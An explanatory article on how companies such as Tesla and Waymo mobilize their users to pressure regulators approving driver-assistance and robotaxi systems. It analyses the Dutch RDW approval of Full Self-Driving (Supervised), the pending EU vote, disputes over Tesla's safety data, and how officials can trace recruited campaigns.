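# Mobilized user pressure on regulators deciding whether to approve AI systems

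## Approval decisions on AI systems and the people who press on them

Some AI systems need a public authority's approval before they can be sold or used on the road. A company waiting for approval sometimes asks its customers to urge the authority to grant it. Mobilized user pressure consists of the messages, calls or testimony that officials receive from a product's real users at the company's prompting.

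Pressure from users usually reaches officials while they are still testing the system. On 22 November 2025, while the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, was assessing Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla posted a message on X asking its drivers to thank RDW and express their enthusiasm about the schedule. The software takes over several driving tasks while the human driver stays responsible. RDW thanked those who had already written and asked everyone else not to, explaining that the messages took up customer-service time and would have "no impact whatsoever" on whether the schedule held. RDW could approve the software only after a convincing demonstration of safety.

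This reply to the public is clear enough, but it does not settle what an official should do with the mail. Among thousands of messages, one may describe a junction where the software brakes for no reason and the testers never drove, while many probably repeat the company's wording. An official who discards them all loses the report about the junction, but counting them favors whichever company has the longest customer list. Electrek (2026) reported that RDW approved the system in April 2026, at first for the Netherlands only. The approval came after the messages, but that does not show whether they made a difference.

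### Approving a product, writing a rule, acting against a product in use

An approval decision is an official choice to allow, refuse, delay or attach conditions to the sale or use of a particular product. Regulators also write rules for whole classes of products and act against products already in use. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates driverless cars, does all three.

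The California DMV approves autonomous vehicles by issuing permits. A manufacturer that wants to run a driverless service must first test with a safety driver, then test without one, and then apply for commercial deployment. According to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles at each phase. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The department then judges that company's vehicles on a single file of evidence.

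The department used a different process to write those requirements. It issued a draft in August 2024, held a workshop, made a formal proposal in April 2025, held a hearing, and adopted the final text on 28 April 2026. It revised the text twice, the first time in response to public comments, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

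In August 2023, after robotaxis run by the company Cruise had blocked emergency responders and one had collided with a fire truck, Cruise and California's Department of Motor Vehicles agreed to halve the fleet. That October, a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The department took away Cruise's permission to operate without a driver, following claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging.

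Users' messages play a different role in rulemaking, approval and enforcement. An agency writing a rule invites comments so that they can change the text. Approval files are largely closed to outsiders. RDW does not share details of pending applications because they contain commercially sensitive information, so Tesla owners were writing about tests whose results they could not see. In enforcement, users may lose something they already have. Evidence that comments change rules is therefore, on its own, only weak evidence that messages influence approval decisions.

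### Which AI systems need permission

In Europe, driver-assistance systems need type approval, in which an authority certifies that a type of vehicle or component meets the legal requirements before the maker may sell it. *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, from RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says RDW grants about 50,000 such approvals a year, so a system that attracts a campaign is a rare exception among routine decisions. In the United States, carmakers can essentially certify their own vehicles, as *Dutch authorities have officially approved Tesla's FSD self-driving tech* points out, so American owners of the same car have no comparable decision to write to a regulator about. Robotaxis in California, however, cannot be deployed on public roads until the California DMV approves an application.

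Some medical software also needs permission, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority only over software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. That definition excludes administrative software, electronic patient records, programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle without addressing a disease, and some tools that advise clinicians who can check the reasoning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most AI devices that meet the definition reach the market through a route for moderate-risk products, in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. By September 2026 the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 AI devices, none of which used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. One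 generative AI product, a patient-facing application from RecovryAI, received the FDA's "breakthrough" designation in March 2026, which is not an authorization to sell.

Most general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, need no prior approval. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, and it disclaims any intent to create a licensing regime (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nonetheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is one, because the White House did not publish the testing framework it finalized in August (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

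In the European Union, providers of models that pose systemic risks must notify the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. They do not have to wait for its consent, though the Commission has been able to fine them for breaking their obligations since 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. China comes closest to requiring approval, since generative AI services there that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must complete a filing or registration, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator had counted 988 filed services as of 30 June 2026, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*. Legislators elsewhere have proposed laws that would require permission for frontier models, but for now the approval decisions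 that users can press regulators on are mostly for vehicles and medical devices.

### Two errors, and who notices them

A regulator can approve something harmful, or it can refuse or delay something useful. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015), a study of how the FDA handles uncertainty about drugs, calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. This section does not use the statistical labels "type I" and "type II" because writers on regulation disagree about which error is which.

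*The Australian experiment*, a paper on public funding for surgical and diagnostic procedures, argues that approving a harmful procedure is a self-correcting error with identifiable victims, whereas a wrongful refusal persists and its victims cannot be identified. When a product in use injures people, somebody reports the injuries, and the regulator can add a warning or withdraw the product. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite a count showing that, of 548 new drugs the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, 45 later acquired the agency's most serious warning and 16 left the market. Nobody can compile a matching list of patients who would have lived had a delayed drug arrived sooner, because a drug that stays off the market produces no record of whom it would have saved.

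"Self-correcting" is optimistic, though, because correction depends on someone collecting the reports and being able to trace an injury to the product. After a car crash, tracing the injury may require data that only the manufacturer holds.

Officials who want to avoid blame will lean toward the error that draws less of it. In Viscusi and Zeckhauser's simple model of this, a drug is worth approving when *i* is greater than *w* × *r*, where *i* is the increase in a patient's chance of survival from the drug's benefits, *r* is the reduction from its side effects, and *w* is the weight the decision-maker puts on a death from the drug relative to a life saved by it. If *w* is 1.5, a drug that saves 15 patients in 100 and kills 10 just breaks even. An official who weighs the deaths more heavily will refuse it and give up a net gain of five lives per 100 patients. They favor setting *w* at 1, which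 maximizes the number of survivors, and argue that the FDA in effect sets it higher.

In their model, the same person gets the benefit and bears the risk. This fits a cancer patient deciding whether to take a drug, but it fits driver assistance less well because pedestrians who didn't buy the car bear part of the risk. A regulator could reasonably give extra weight to harm to people who never accepted that risk.

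Organized users change which victims an official sees. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a free-market critique, maintains that FDA officials have been heavily criticized for withholding drugs only in rare cases where patients were well organized and vocal, above all in the AIDS epidemic. Such criticism gives officials a reason not to delay, so a campaign can push an overly cautious agency in the right direction. But the people who write to an agency are not always the people whom delay harms. A dying patient who asks for a drug is both, while a car owner who asks for a driving feature may simply want it. The people whom the feature would save from a crash don't know that it would, so they don't write, and neither do the people whom a car using it would hit.

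### Who is behind the messages

Some users give officials their opinions without any company prompting them. The family of Abigail Burroughs, who had head and neck cancer, tried and failed to get permission for her to take the drug Erbitux before it was approved. A federal appeals court later held that patients have no constitutional right to unapproved drugs.

Tesla's message of November 2025 is an example of mobilized user pressure. The drivers were real, many were no doubt sincere, and anyone could see who had asked them to write. In ordinary lobbying, a company speaks to officials itself, without involving its users. Tesla did this too. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company privately pushed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000.

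Astroturfing means presenting a campaign as independent public opinion while hiding who organized it, paid for it or wrote its messages. The sociologist Edward Walker, who studied the consultants that run such efforts for corporate clients, gave Henry Farrell the example of Working Families for Wal-Mart, a group from around 2005 that misrepresented its funding, all of which came from Wal-Mart. Walker's definition also covers campaigns that give participants heavy rewards, disclosed or not.

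Astroturfing differs from mobilization because it involves concealment, and it can involve real users. If a company drafts letters for its customers and then tells the regulator they were spontaneous, that is astroturfing, even if every signature is genuine. Prompting alone does not discredit anyone. Walker calls unprompted grassroots activity "something of a myth", since effective organizing takes money and staff whoever does it. In Walker's account, the more successful consultants find supporters with their own interest in the cause and are open about the client. Prompting does affect who takes part, because consultants who must recruit large numbers of people approach those most likely to say yes. A carmaker's list of satisfied owners would serve the same purpose.

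### What counts as distortion

A campaign distorts a regulator's decision if the regulator would have decided differently without it, given the same evidence and lawful considerations. That evidence includes any facts the campaign itself brought in. Knowing who sent the messages is not enough to tell whether they distorted the decision.

A medical agency is reviewing a wristband whose software detects epileptic seizures during sleep and phones a relative or neighbor. The law requires the agency to approve a device if its benefits outweigh its risks. In trials the band missed one seizure in five. The staff assume that families who now check on the sleeper at night will stop once they own the band, so they draft a refusal. The company asks trial participants to write to the agency, and 3,000 messages arrive. Most only praise the band, but 200 come from people who live alone and have never had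 anyone check on them at night. The staff confirm with epilepsy clinics that such patients are common. The band would catch four in five of these patients' seizures without replacing any nighttime checks, so the agency approves it for people who live alone.

The campaign changed the agency's decision but did not distort it. The agency would have refused approval without the fact that the campaign added to the file. It would have granted the same limited approval if a neurologist had supplied that fact in a letter and there had been no campaign. The difference between those two outcomes is the effect of the information. Distortion is any difference between the second outcome and the actual decision, and here there is none.

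Without the two hundred messages, the director reads only the 2,800 letters of praise, fears the newspapers and overrules the staff. This is distortion, because the same file without the letters would have led to a refusal. Two years later, hospital records might show that families kept checking at night after all and that the band prevented deaths. The approval would then have been correct, but the director had no grounds for it at the time and would have approved a useless band because of the same letters.

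User pressure can influence an approval without distorting the outcome. Suppose an agency's staff draft an approval on good evidence, and the director signs it unread because of mail from users. The director's reason was bad, but the agency would have approved the system anyway. Anyone reviewing the decision afterwards has to examine the reasons as well as the result.

The statute determines which considerations an agency may weigh. If these include convenience or access, users' wishes are relevant. If the agency may consider only safety, users' enthusiasm is irrelevant, though their reports of faults still matter. Pressure can also distort a decision to the company's disadvantage, as when officials tighten the conditions because the campaign irritated them. It can also affect only the timing, as when an agency decides in March what it would otherwise have decided in June.

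Distortion is a narrower idea than regulatory capture. It concerns a single decision and needs no proof of intent. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. They argue that proving capture requires a testable account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it, and evidence that industry action was effective enough to have plausibly caused part of the move. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that the public interest can be read from the statutes legislators passed.

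Carpenter and Moss's warning about evidence also applies to AI approvals. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney assured a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission would come to see things the railroads' way. His letter is evidence only of what he expected, though later writers cited it as proof of capture. Similarly, a company's boast that its users won an approval doesn't prove that they did, and neither does the approval itself.

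Distortion can also improve a decision, because the definition compares what an agency decides under pressure with what it would have decided otherwise, and its usual judgment may be flawed. If Viscusi and Zeckhauser are right that a drug regulator puts too much weight on errors of commission, a campaign that frightens it into approving a good drug improves the decision even though it distorts it.

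## Tesla owners and the approval of supervised self-driving in Europe

Reuters investigated Tesla's campaign in Europe using hundreds of pages of emails between the company and vehicle regulators in seven countries, which it obtained through public-records requests. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reprints the main investigation. The emails cover messages from owners and Tesla's private dealings with RDW. Those dealings began in late 2024, a year before the company asked its customers for help.

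By then many owners had bought Full Self-Driving years earlier and had never been able to use it in Europe. One of them, Alexander Kristensen, paid 77,000 Swedish kronor (about $8,000) for it in 2021, according to *He won a victory for Tesla's European owners* (Hetzner, 2025). In the summer of 2025 he campaigned, without asking Tesla for help, for Stockholm to let the company test the software there. The city's traffic authority received "a lot of emails and complaints" from Tesla enthusiasts but refused the permit. It cited accidents in other countries and safety concerns it found in Tesla's own data, and it also lacked the staff for the project.

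### Musk's appeal and the emails that followed

At Tesla's annual shareholder meeting in November 2025, chief executive Elon Musk said the company needed approval in Europe and encouraged customers to put pressure on regulators. Many owners then emailed regulators. Regulators in several countries wrote to one another about the volume of emails, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. One Norwegian owner warned that if regulators refused approval, people could die whom the technology would have saved.

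Days after Musk's speech, Stein-Helge Mundal of the Norwegian Public Roads Administration complained that regulators would "need to use a lot of effort to answer misled consumers". Ivan Komusanac, who manages Tesla's EU policy, apologized and acknowledged that regulators elsewhere had complained too. "Such emails are usually not helpful for the approval process," Komusanac wrote. His reply shows he knew that regulators found the messages a burden, but he was apologizing to an annoyed official, so it doesn't prove that Tesla thought the appeals were useless.

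The letters told regulators little new. Several Norwegian owners cited Tesla's own safety report, and one argued that the technology could cut accidents by up to 90%, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*. Mundal replied that Tesla had produced the figures itself and that they were hard to reconcile with official accident statistics. Tesla had already sent RDW a link to its safety report in November 2024. Ordinary owners could not describe how the software behaved on European roads, because Tesla had not yet released it to customers there. Some had tried it in America, as Kristensen did in Texas, but RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable. Norway is also outside the EU and has no vote on EU approval.

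Tesla's post of 22 November asked drivers to thank RDW. It concerned February 2026, when Tesla was due, under a schedule agreed with RDW, to demonstrate that the system met the required standards. CleanTechnica's *Tesla “Full Self Driving” Peer Pressure in the Netherlands* (2025) described the post as an attempt at peer pressure by a company that had lost patience. Thanking an authority before it has met a deadline makes missing that deadline more embarrassing. RDW answered that it did not yet know whether the schedule would hold.

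The schedule slipped. In 2026 Tesla's European account again named a date when it expected approval, and RDW again replied in public. RDW said that the joint testing program had started about 18 months earlier and was in its final phase, and that the regulator would decide once it had assessed all the results. It approved the system on 10 April 2026.

### What RDW approved and what the EU has to decide

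RDW has not disclosed how it evaluated the system or why it concluded that the system was safe. Its public explanation of the approval stressed how closely the car monitors the driver. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel, though the hands need not be on it. A driver who stops paying attention gets a series of warnings, and the car eventually disables the system temporarily. In April RDW argued that this strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver-assistance systems. By June it was calling the system only "at least as safe" as the others, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*.

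The Dutch approval is provisional because the software allows hands-free driving on city streets, and existing EU rules permit that only on highways. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation lets a manufacturer seek an exemption for new technology. The manufacturer first has to satisfy one national authority, which can then approve the system for its own country. That country applies to the European Commission on the manufacturer's behalf, and the member states vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. Until the vote, each country can choose to recognize the provisional approval on its own roads.

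Approval requires yes votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states (55%), and those states must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany and France together have about a third of that population, so if neither voted yes, Tesla would need the votes of nearly every other country.

Officials have given different accounts of what would happen if the vote fails. RDW told the public in November 2025 that the exemption would remain valid in the Netherlands and that other countries could still adopt it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns* (2026) reported that, according to the Danish road authority, a rejection would end the Dutch approval after six months, and the other national approvals would end as a result. If the Danish account is right, drivers who already use the system could lose it.

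Tesla used *Article 39*, its online dashboard of evidence, to request five exemptions from the United Nations regulation on driver-assistance systems. Two would let the software begin maneuvers such as lane changes without telling drivers to put their hands on the wheel, provided a camera can monitor the driver. One of these covers highways and the other covers all other roads. A third would let the software begin a maneuver even if it had just warned the driver to pay attention. The last two would let it corner harder than the regulation allows and, in certain cases, exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic.

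The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an advocacy group, objected to the procedure. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC warned that an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities across Europe based on one national approval. The complaint has some merit because other countries are relying heavily on Dutch research that the public cannot read. The procedure also made RDW a valuable target for pressure, since its approval made all the others possible.

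### Tesla's private negotiations with RDW

According to Lambert, a Tesla employee told RDW in November 2024, a year before Musk's appeal to customers, that starting vehicle tests by the end of the month was "mission critical for our leadership". The employee also said that the leadership would "measure the goodwill" of the authority by whether it met that date.

European rules require manufacturers to pay for the work of assessing their vehicles. In April 2025 RDW billed Tesla €365,000 for five months of this work. Tesla called this an "extremely high cost" and withheld payment until RDW provided an hourly account of each employee's time on the project. It also objected to paying for five RDW employees to visit its factory near Berlin. A week after the complaint, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority could "adjust or reduce the required effort".

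Tesla argued that its own test reports should be enough and that RDW inspectors did not need to travel to watch the tests. RDW offered to monitor some of them remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about how it sends software updates to cars, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details". RDW also agreed to Tesla's request for advance information about the planned tests and the names of the safety drivers, according to *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026).

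Testing on public roads takes coordination, so there may be ordinary reasons to share a plan and the names of drivers, although advance notice also gives a company time to prepare for particular tests. The exchange about updates matters more, because a manufacturer can change how an approved car drives by sending it new software. An authority that doesn't look closely at the update process is trusting the company with every later version.

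Five experts on the regulation of autonomous vehicles read the correspondence for Reuters and raised concerns about RDW's impartiality. RDW employees had often answered Tesla in a conciliatory tone and written of "shared" or "mutual" objectives. RDW did not comment on the emails, but told Reuters that it assesses every manufacturer's systems "objectively and independently" and that contact with manufacturers is routine and does not make its assessments less thorough. Comparing this correspondence with RDW's handling of other carmakers would test that defense, but the emails Reuters obtained concern only Tesla.

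Tesla also pressed for secrecy. In April 2025 one of its representatives asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document, and declined to send more information until the matter was clear. RDW denies withholding anything at Tesla's request and says it decides for itself what counts as a trade secret. It blacked out large parts of the emails it released and has not published its test results. "We say: Trust us on this, we tested it extensively," its general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Reuters. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped draft European rules on automated driving, saw no reason why the testing details couldn't be public.

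### Tesla's safety data

Four days after the Dutch approval, Komusanac asked Swedish regulators for a similar one and attached a slide presentation. In it, Tesla claimed that its cars using the software travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver, and that the software could have saved 32,000 lives. Tesla counted its own cars' crashes only when an airbag opened, but compared them with national figures that include much milder crashes. The average American vehicle is also much older than the average Tesla and lacks newer safety features. Tesla arrived at 32,000 lives by assuming that its cars would replace every vehicle in the United States, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

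When Reuters reported in June 2026 that Tesla had given these statistics to regulators, RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and had run its own tests on tracks and public roads. It said it had also "validated, tested and audited" data that Tesla collected during the testing. The Dutch transport minister, Vincent Karremans, also denied that RDW had based its approval on Tesla's statistics (Sterling, *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*). He refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). RDW also rejected the claim that Tesla had given it misleading data (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026).

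The Norwegian roads administration reviewed data from the assessment by RDW, the Dutch regulator, and found that it differed from the data on Tesla's website, which makes the cars look safer. This suggests that RDW gathered its own evidence, though it doesn't show how good that evidence was.

Tesla's dashboard, which it shared with EU regulators in April and published in September, includes more than 793,000 miles that Tesla's engineering drivers covered with the software in eight European countries. Tesla reports no collisions caused by the software's performance over that distance, which is too short to establish a crash rate. In 2025 the engineering cars covered about 756,000 miles in Europe, while European customers drove comparable Teslas by hand for about 8.9 billion miles, nearly 12,000 times as far.

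For Europe, Tesla relied on surrogate measures, which are quick to collect and stand in for the outcome that matters. It counted events such as hard braking, sharp cornering and honking, and recorded how often drivers used their turn signals. In Europe, automatic emergency braking activated 77 to 97% less often with the software than in manually driven Teslas. Seven traffic-safety researchers who examined the method for Reuters considered honking and turn signals poor indicators of crash danger. They considered hard braking a better indicator, but one whose relation to crash rates is still not well established. A programmer can make software use turn signals every time, for example, without making it any better at detecting cyclists.

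The researchers also objected to comparing trained engineers with ordinary owners, since engineers know how the software works. All seven concluded that the study provides no evidence that the software prevents fatal crashes. Tesla cautions in the dashboard that its comparisons across whole fleets do not establish cause. Tesla could separate highways from city streets but could not adjust for weather, time of day or heavy traffic, and drivers may switch the software on when the driving is easy. Tesla also tested the software on fixed routes in six European cities under varied conditions, and reported a pass rate above 99% in more than 230,000 trials. In roundabouts, the software passed 98.9% of 6,974 trials and failed about 77, though Tesla classed none of the failures as critical to safety.

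Customers began to supply European data once the first countries had allowed the system. On 1 September 2026 Tesla announced a collision rate 4.1 times lower than that of its manually driven cars, based on more than 100 million kilometers of driving in five countries, according to Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*. Cars with the software had 12 collisions and manually driven cars had 627, which implies that the manually driven cars covered about 13 times the distance, if Tesla pooled all the roads. With only 12 collisions, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 8 through chance alone. These figures are better evidence than honking because they count crashes among ordinary owners. But owners chose when to use the software, and all the driving took place after RDW's decision.

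### Speeding and the search for votes

Regulators in other countries also had doubts. In January 2026 a Finnish official, Jukka Juhola, asked colleagues whether Tesla was really introducing hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. Hans Nordin, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency, questioned whether the name "Full Self-Driving" would mislead buyers. In April he was "quite surprised" to learn that the software could exceed speed limits. Other officials were impressed, including a Danish regulator, Frank Schack Rasmussen, who wrote that the cars "did perform very well" in Copenhagen's rush hour.

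After Reuters published these emails in May as signs of "marked skepticism", the Danish Road Traffic Authority protested. It said that it "has at no time expressed either positive or negative opinions" about approving the system, and that the law requires it to keep such cases confidential. *Denmark debunks media FSD reports like Reuters'* (Alvarez, 2026) quoted the statement in full. Both accounts can be true, because officials discuss doubts with colleagues long before their authority takes a position. The only Danish remark Reuters quoted on the car's performance was favorable, and Denmark had allowed the system by June. The emails are good evidence of which problems regulators noticed, but much weaker evidence of how their countries would decide.

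In a letter of 30 April to the EU committee, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. It argued that letting automated systems speed systematically would undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation. The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body, casts Sweden's vote and was still working out its position in June. Estonia shared the concern about speeding but approved the system for its own roads because the driver remains responsible.

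Tesla had offered the committee a study of 708 occasions on which its cars exceeded the detected speed limit in Europe. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car went no faster than the median of the traffic around it. This comparison answers the worry that the software drives faster than people do, but not the Swedish complaint that a regulator would be approving a machine that breaks the law.

On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved a set of changes requested by Tesla, including a cut in the permitted speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a 50 km/h road, this lowered the highest permitted speed from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. The Swedish letter had asked Tesla to remove the feature, so a smaller margin doesn't fully meet that request. Claims Journal also reported that a Belgian safety group had found the system often misreads speed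 limits. A car that mistakes a 30 km/h street for a 50 km/h one could drive at 55 km/h and stay within its 10% margin.

Larger countries have meanwhile moved toward supporting Tesla. Germany's transport minister backed rapid EU approval in October, as Tesla offered to rename the system (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). Tesla now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. France had refused in July, citing speeding and inadequate checks on the driver's attention. On 4 December its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced that France would vote yes (Loupia, 2026, *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE*).

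The vote has been delayed repeatedly. The committee discussed the subject for 25 minutes on 6 October but did not vote (Loupia, 2026, *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*). Its next meeting moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December, and the Commission confirmed the last date to Reuters (2026, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*). The draft agenda for that meeting lists a possible vote for the first time, according to Faisal (2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*).

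Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counts 12 countries supporting Tesla after Italy's endorsement in November, three short of the 15 it needs. That count is only a rough guide to the result. Estonia had allowed the system on its own roads before deciding how to vote, and France has promised its vote without having approved the system.

### What the owners' messages changed

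Reuters treated the private negotiations, the safety studies and the mobilized owners as parts of one strategy, and concluded that it had worked so far. That conclusion rests largely on the order of events. The evidence differs considerably among the three parts.

According to the emails, RDW's customer service spent time on the owners' messages, Mundal had to write replies, and irritated regulators complained to Tesla. No official in the published extracts moves a date, drops a test or relaxes a condition because owners had written. The February schedule slipped by about two months despite the thank-you messages Tesla had solicited. It might have slipped further without them, but the emails contain no evidence of that.

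This is only moderate evidence that the messages had no influence. RDW's redactions are extensive, and an official who felt under pressure would have little reason to tell Tesla. The emails also come mostly from technical regulators, whereas Tesla asked customers to press government ministers too (Loupia, 2026, *Tesla met la pression sur les régulateurs européens*). Ministers depend more on public support than vehicle inspectors do, and ministers announced both the German and the French positions. If letters from owners had any influence, it was more likely on ministers than on RDW.

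Private negotiation is more closely linked to what RDW did. In response to Tesla's requests, RDW offered remote monitoring to reduce in-person inspection and agreed to provide details of the tests in advance. These changes affected how RDW examined the system, but without RDW's test results, nobody outside can tell whether they affected its decision. RDW might have approved the same system after watching every test in person.

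The present evidence does not show that either kind of pressure led to the approval or to the decisions of the countries that followed. A Greek regulator, for instance, explained the country's plan to approve the system by citing accident data "from the other side of the Atlantic", but the ministry declined to say whether the data came from Tesla. Tesla cut the speed margin as a concession, most likely because it needed votes from governments that objected to speeding.

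France's change of mind can't be attributed to any one cause, because several things happened between July and December. Tesla reduced the speed margin and renamed the product, Germany declared its support, and the first collision figures from European customers appeared. The smaller margin partly addresses France's objection to speeding. France's other objection concerned the driver's attention, so an assessment of its decision depends partly on what the ministry learned about driver monitoring in those five months.

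## Tracing how a company recruits its users

Tesla publicly asked its European owners for help, so regulators could easily connect the appeal with the emails that followed. An official who sees only the emails has to trace them back to the company. Waymo's campaign in Washington, D.C., is a useful example because reporters and bloggers kept copies of most of it.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has tested cars in Washington since 2024 with a human behind the wheel. Before it can sell rides there, it needs a permit to test without a driver and a city law allowing commercial service. It had neither when it appealed to the public, according to *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?*, a detailed history by Masley, who supports robotaxis.

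### The stages of a campaign

A company has to collect names before it can mobilize anyone. In 2025 Waymo invited "current and future Waymo riders" in Washington to sign up for updates, offers and chances to advocate for the service. PoPville's *Bring Waymo to DC in 2026* preserves the appeal. Sign-up pages like this one are evidence of this recruitment, as are the sales figures and waiting lists that companies like to publicize. Officials should ask what the people who write to them already have from the company. A Tesla owner who paid for software years ago has money at stake, while most people on Waymo's Washington list were only waiting for a service.

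Officials should also ask how many people are on a company's mailing list. Waymo emailed its list in February 2026 and said that 1,500 people contacted city leaders in the first 90 minutes, according to *Waymo Asks the DC Public to Pressure Their City Officials*. That would be half of a list of 3,000 people, but only 1.5% of a list of 100,000.

In the same email Waymo blamed the city for the delay, saying that it was nearly ready but that "District leadership has not yet provided the necessary approvals". An official can check such a claim by listing what each side still owed the other when the company made it. In Washington, the law required the District Department of Transportation (DDOT) to report by October 2022 on how to accommodate driverless cars safely. When Waymo sent the email, DDOT had neither submitted that report nor finished the testing rules it drafted in January 2022. RDW's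 schedule, by contrast, depended on a demonstration that Tesla itself had to give.

When a company prompts its users by email or in an app, a burst of messages appears in the agency's mail log within minutes. The company can supply every version of the prompt, the number of people who saw it, and how it chose them. Waymo accepted only people with Washington addresses, which is reasonable when the recipients are local politicians. It would be more troubling if a company prompted only customers who had given it five stars.

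Waymo's email led to a form letter in which the sender said they had observed Waymo's cars around the city over the past year and looked forward to better access and fewer crashes. Waymo urged people to rewrite the letter because personalized messages "have a higher impact". Officials usually recognize a template by its repeated phrases and by the same points in the same order, and rewriting hides both. If they have a copy of the template, they can check which sentences the writer added. Waymo wrote the statement about observing the cars for a year, so someone who had moved to Washington the month before could have sent it.

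Companies can choose the speakers at a hearing as well as the words. In October 2025 Boston's city council heard testimony on an ordinance that would require a human safety operator in every robotaxi. Greg Donnelly, who runs the Carroll Center for the Blind, testified alongside Waymo's policy manager and said that human drivers "routinely" refuse blind riders (Cristantiello, 2025, *‘Attack on our way of life’*). At hearings, the traces of recruitment are the order of speakers, shared panels and matching shirts. It is fair to ask any speaker who invited them and who paid for the trip, and to ask the company whom it left out. The San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board, a city board, took a more guarded view in *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026), which asked the city to regulate Waymo so that it would not worsen transport for people who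 need wheelchair-accessible vehicles or a human's help.

Recruitment through allied organizations is the hardest stage to trace. Waymo publishes a list of the members of its Accessibility Network, including several national organizations for blind people, so an official can compare it with the speakers at a hearing. Donations are harder to trace because American charities generally do not have to name their donors publicly. The official has to ask each group whether it received money, free rides or other help from the company, and whether it held the same position before receiving that help.

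An effort that starts independently can also join an organized one later. In *I just connected with someone at Waymo*, Baier (2025) told the signers of a Boston petition that Waymo's head of public policy campaigns would connect him with another group that had "a few thousand active people". Baier may have started the petition without help, but an official would want to know which signatures and messages came before that contact and which came after.

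### How officials responded in Washington, Boston and New York

Waymo used paid lobbying as well as letters in Washington. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found in disclosure filings that the company was paying $10,000 a month to a firm started by a former council member and another $10,000 a month to a lobbyist at a large law firm. Stephanie Dock, who manages DDOT's autonomous vehicle program, said on a panel in 2025 that companies have "political levers" that she, "as a lowly staffer", did not.

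City officials mostly blamed one another. Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transportation committee, wanted DDOT's report before holding hearings on any bill, and in December 2025 he blamed the mayor for not issuing permits. "It's not us," an official in the mayor's administration told Axios two weeks after Waymo's email. DDOT said it expected to propose recommendations later in the year. The letters could embarrass the department into finishing its report, but they could not replace the report Allen was waiting for.

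Allen later introduced a bill that would allow Waymo to operate. The letters may have contributed, but so may the lobbyists and two *Washington Post* editorials about the delay. In October 2026 Janeese Lewis George, the presumptive next mayor, called rushing legalization "irresponsible" because of the jobs that AI is likely to displace (Prince Of Petworth, *JLG*, 2026). A local union that shares this worry had endorsed her for mayor.

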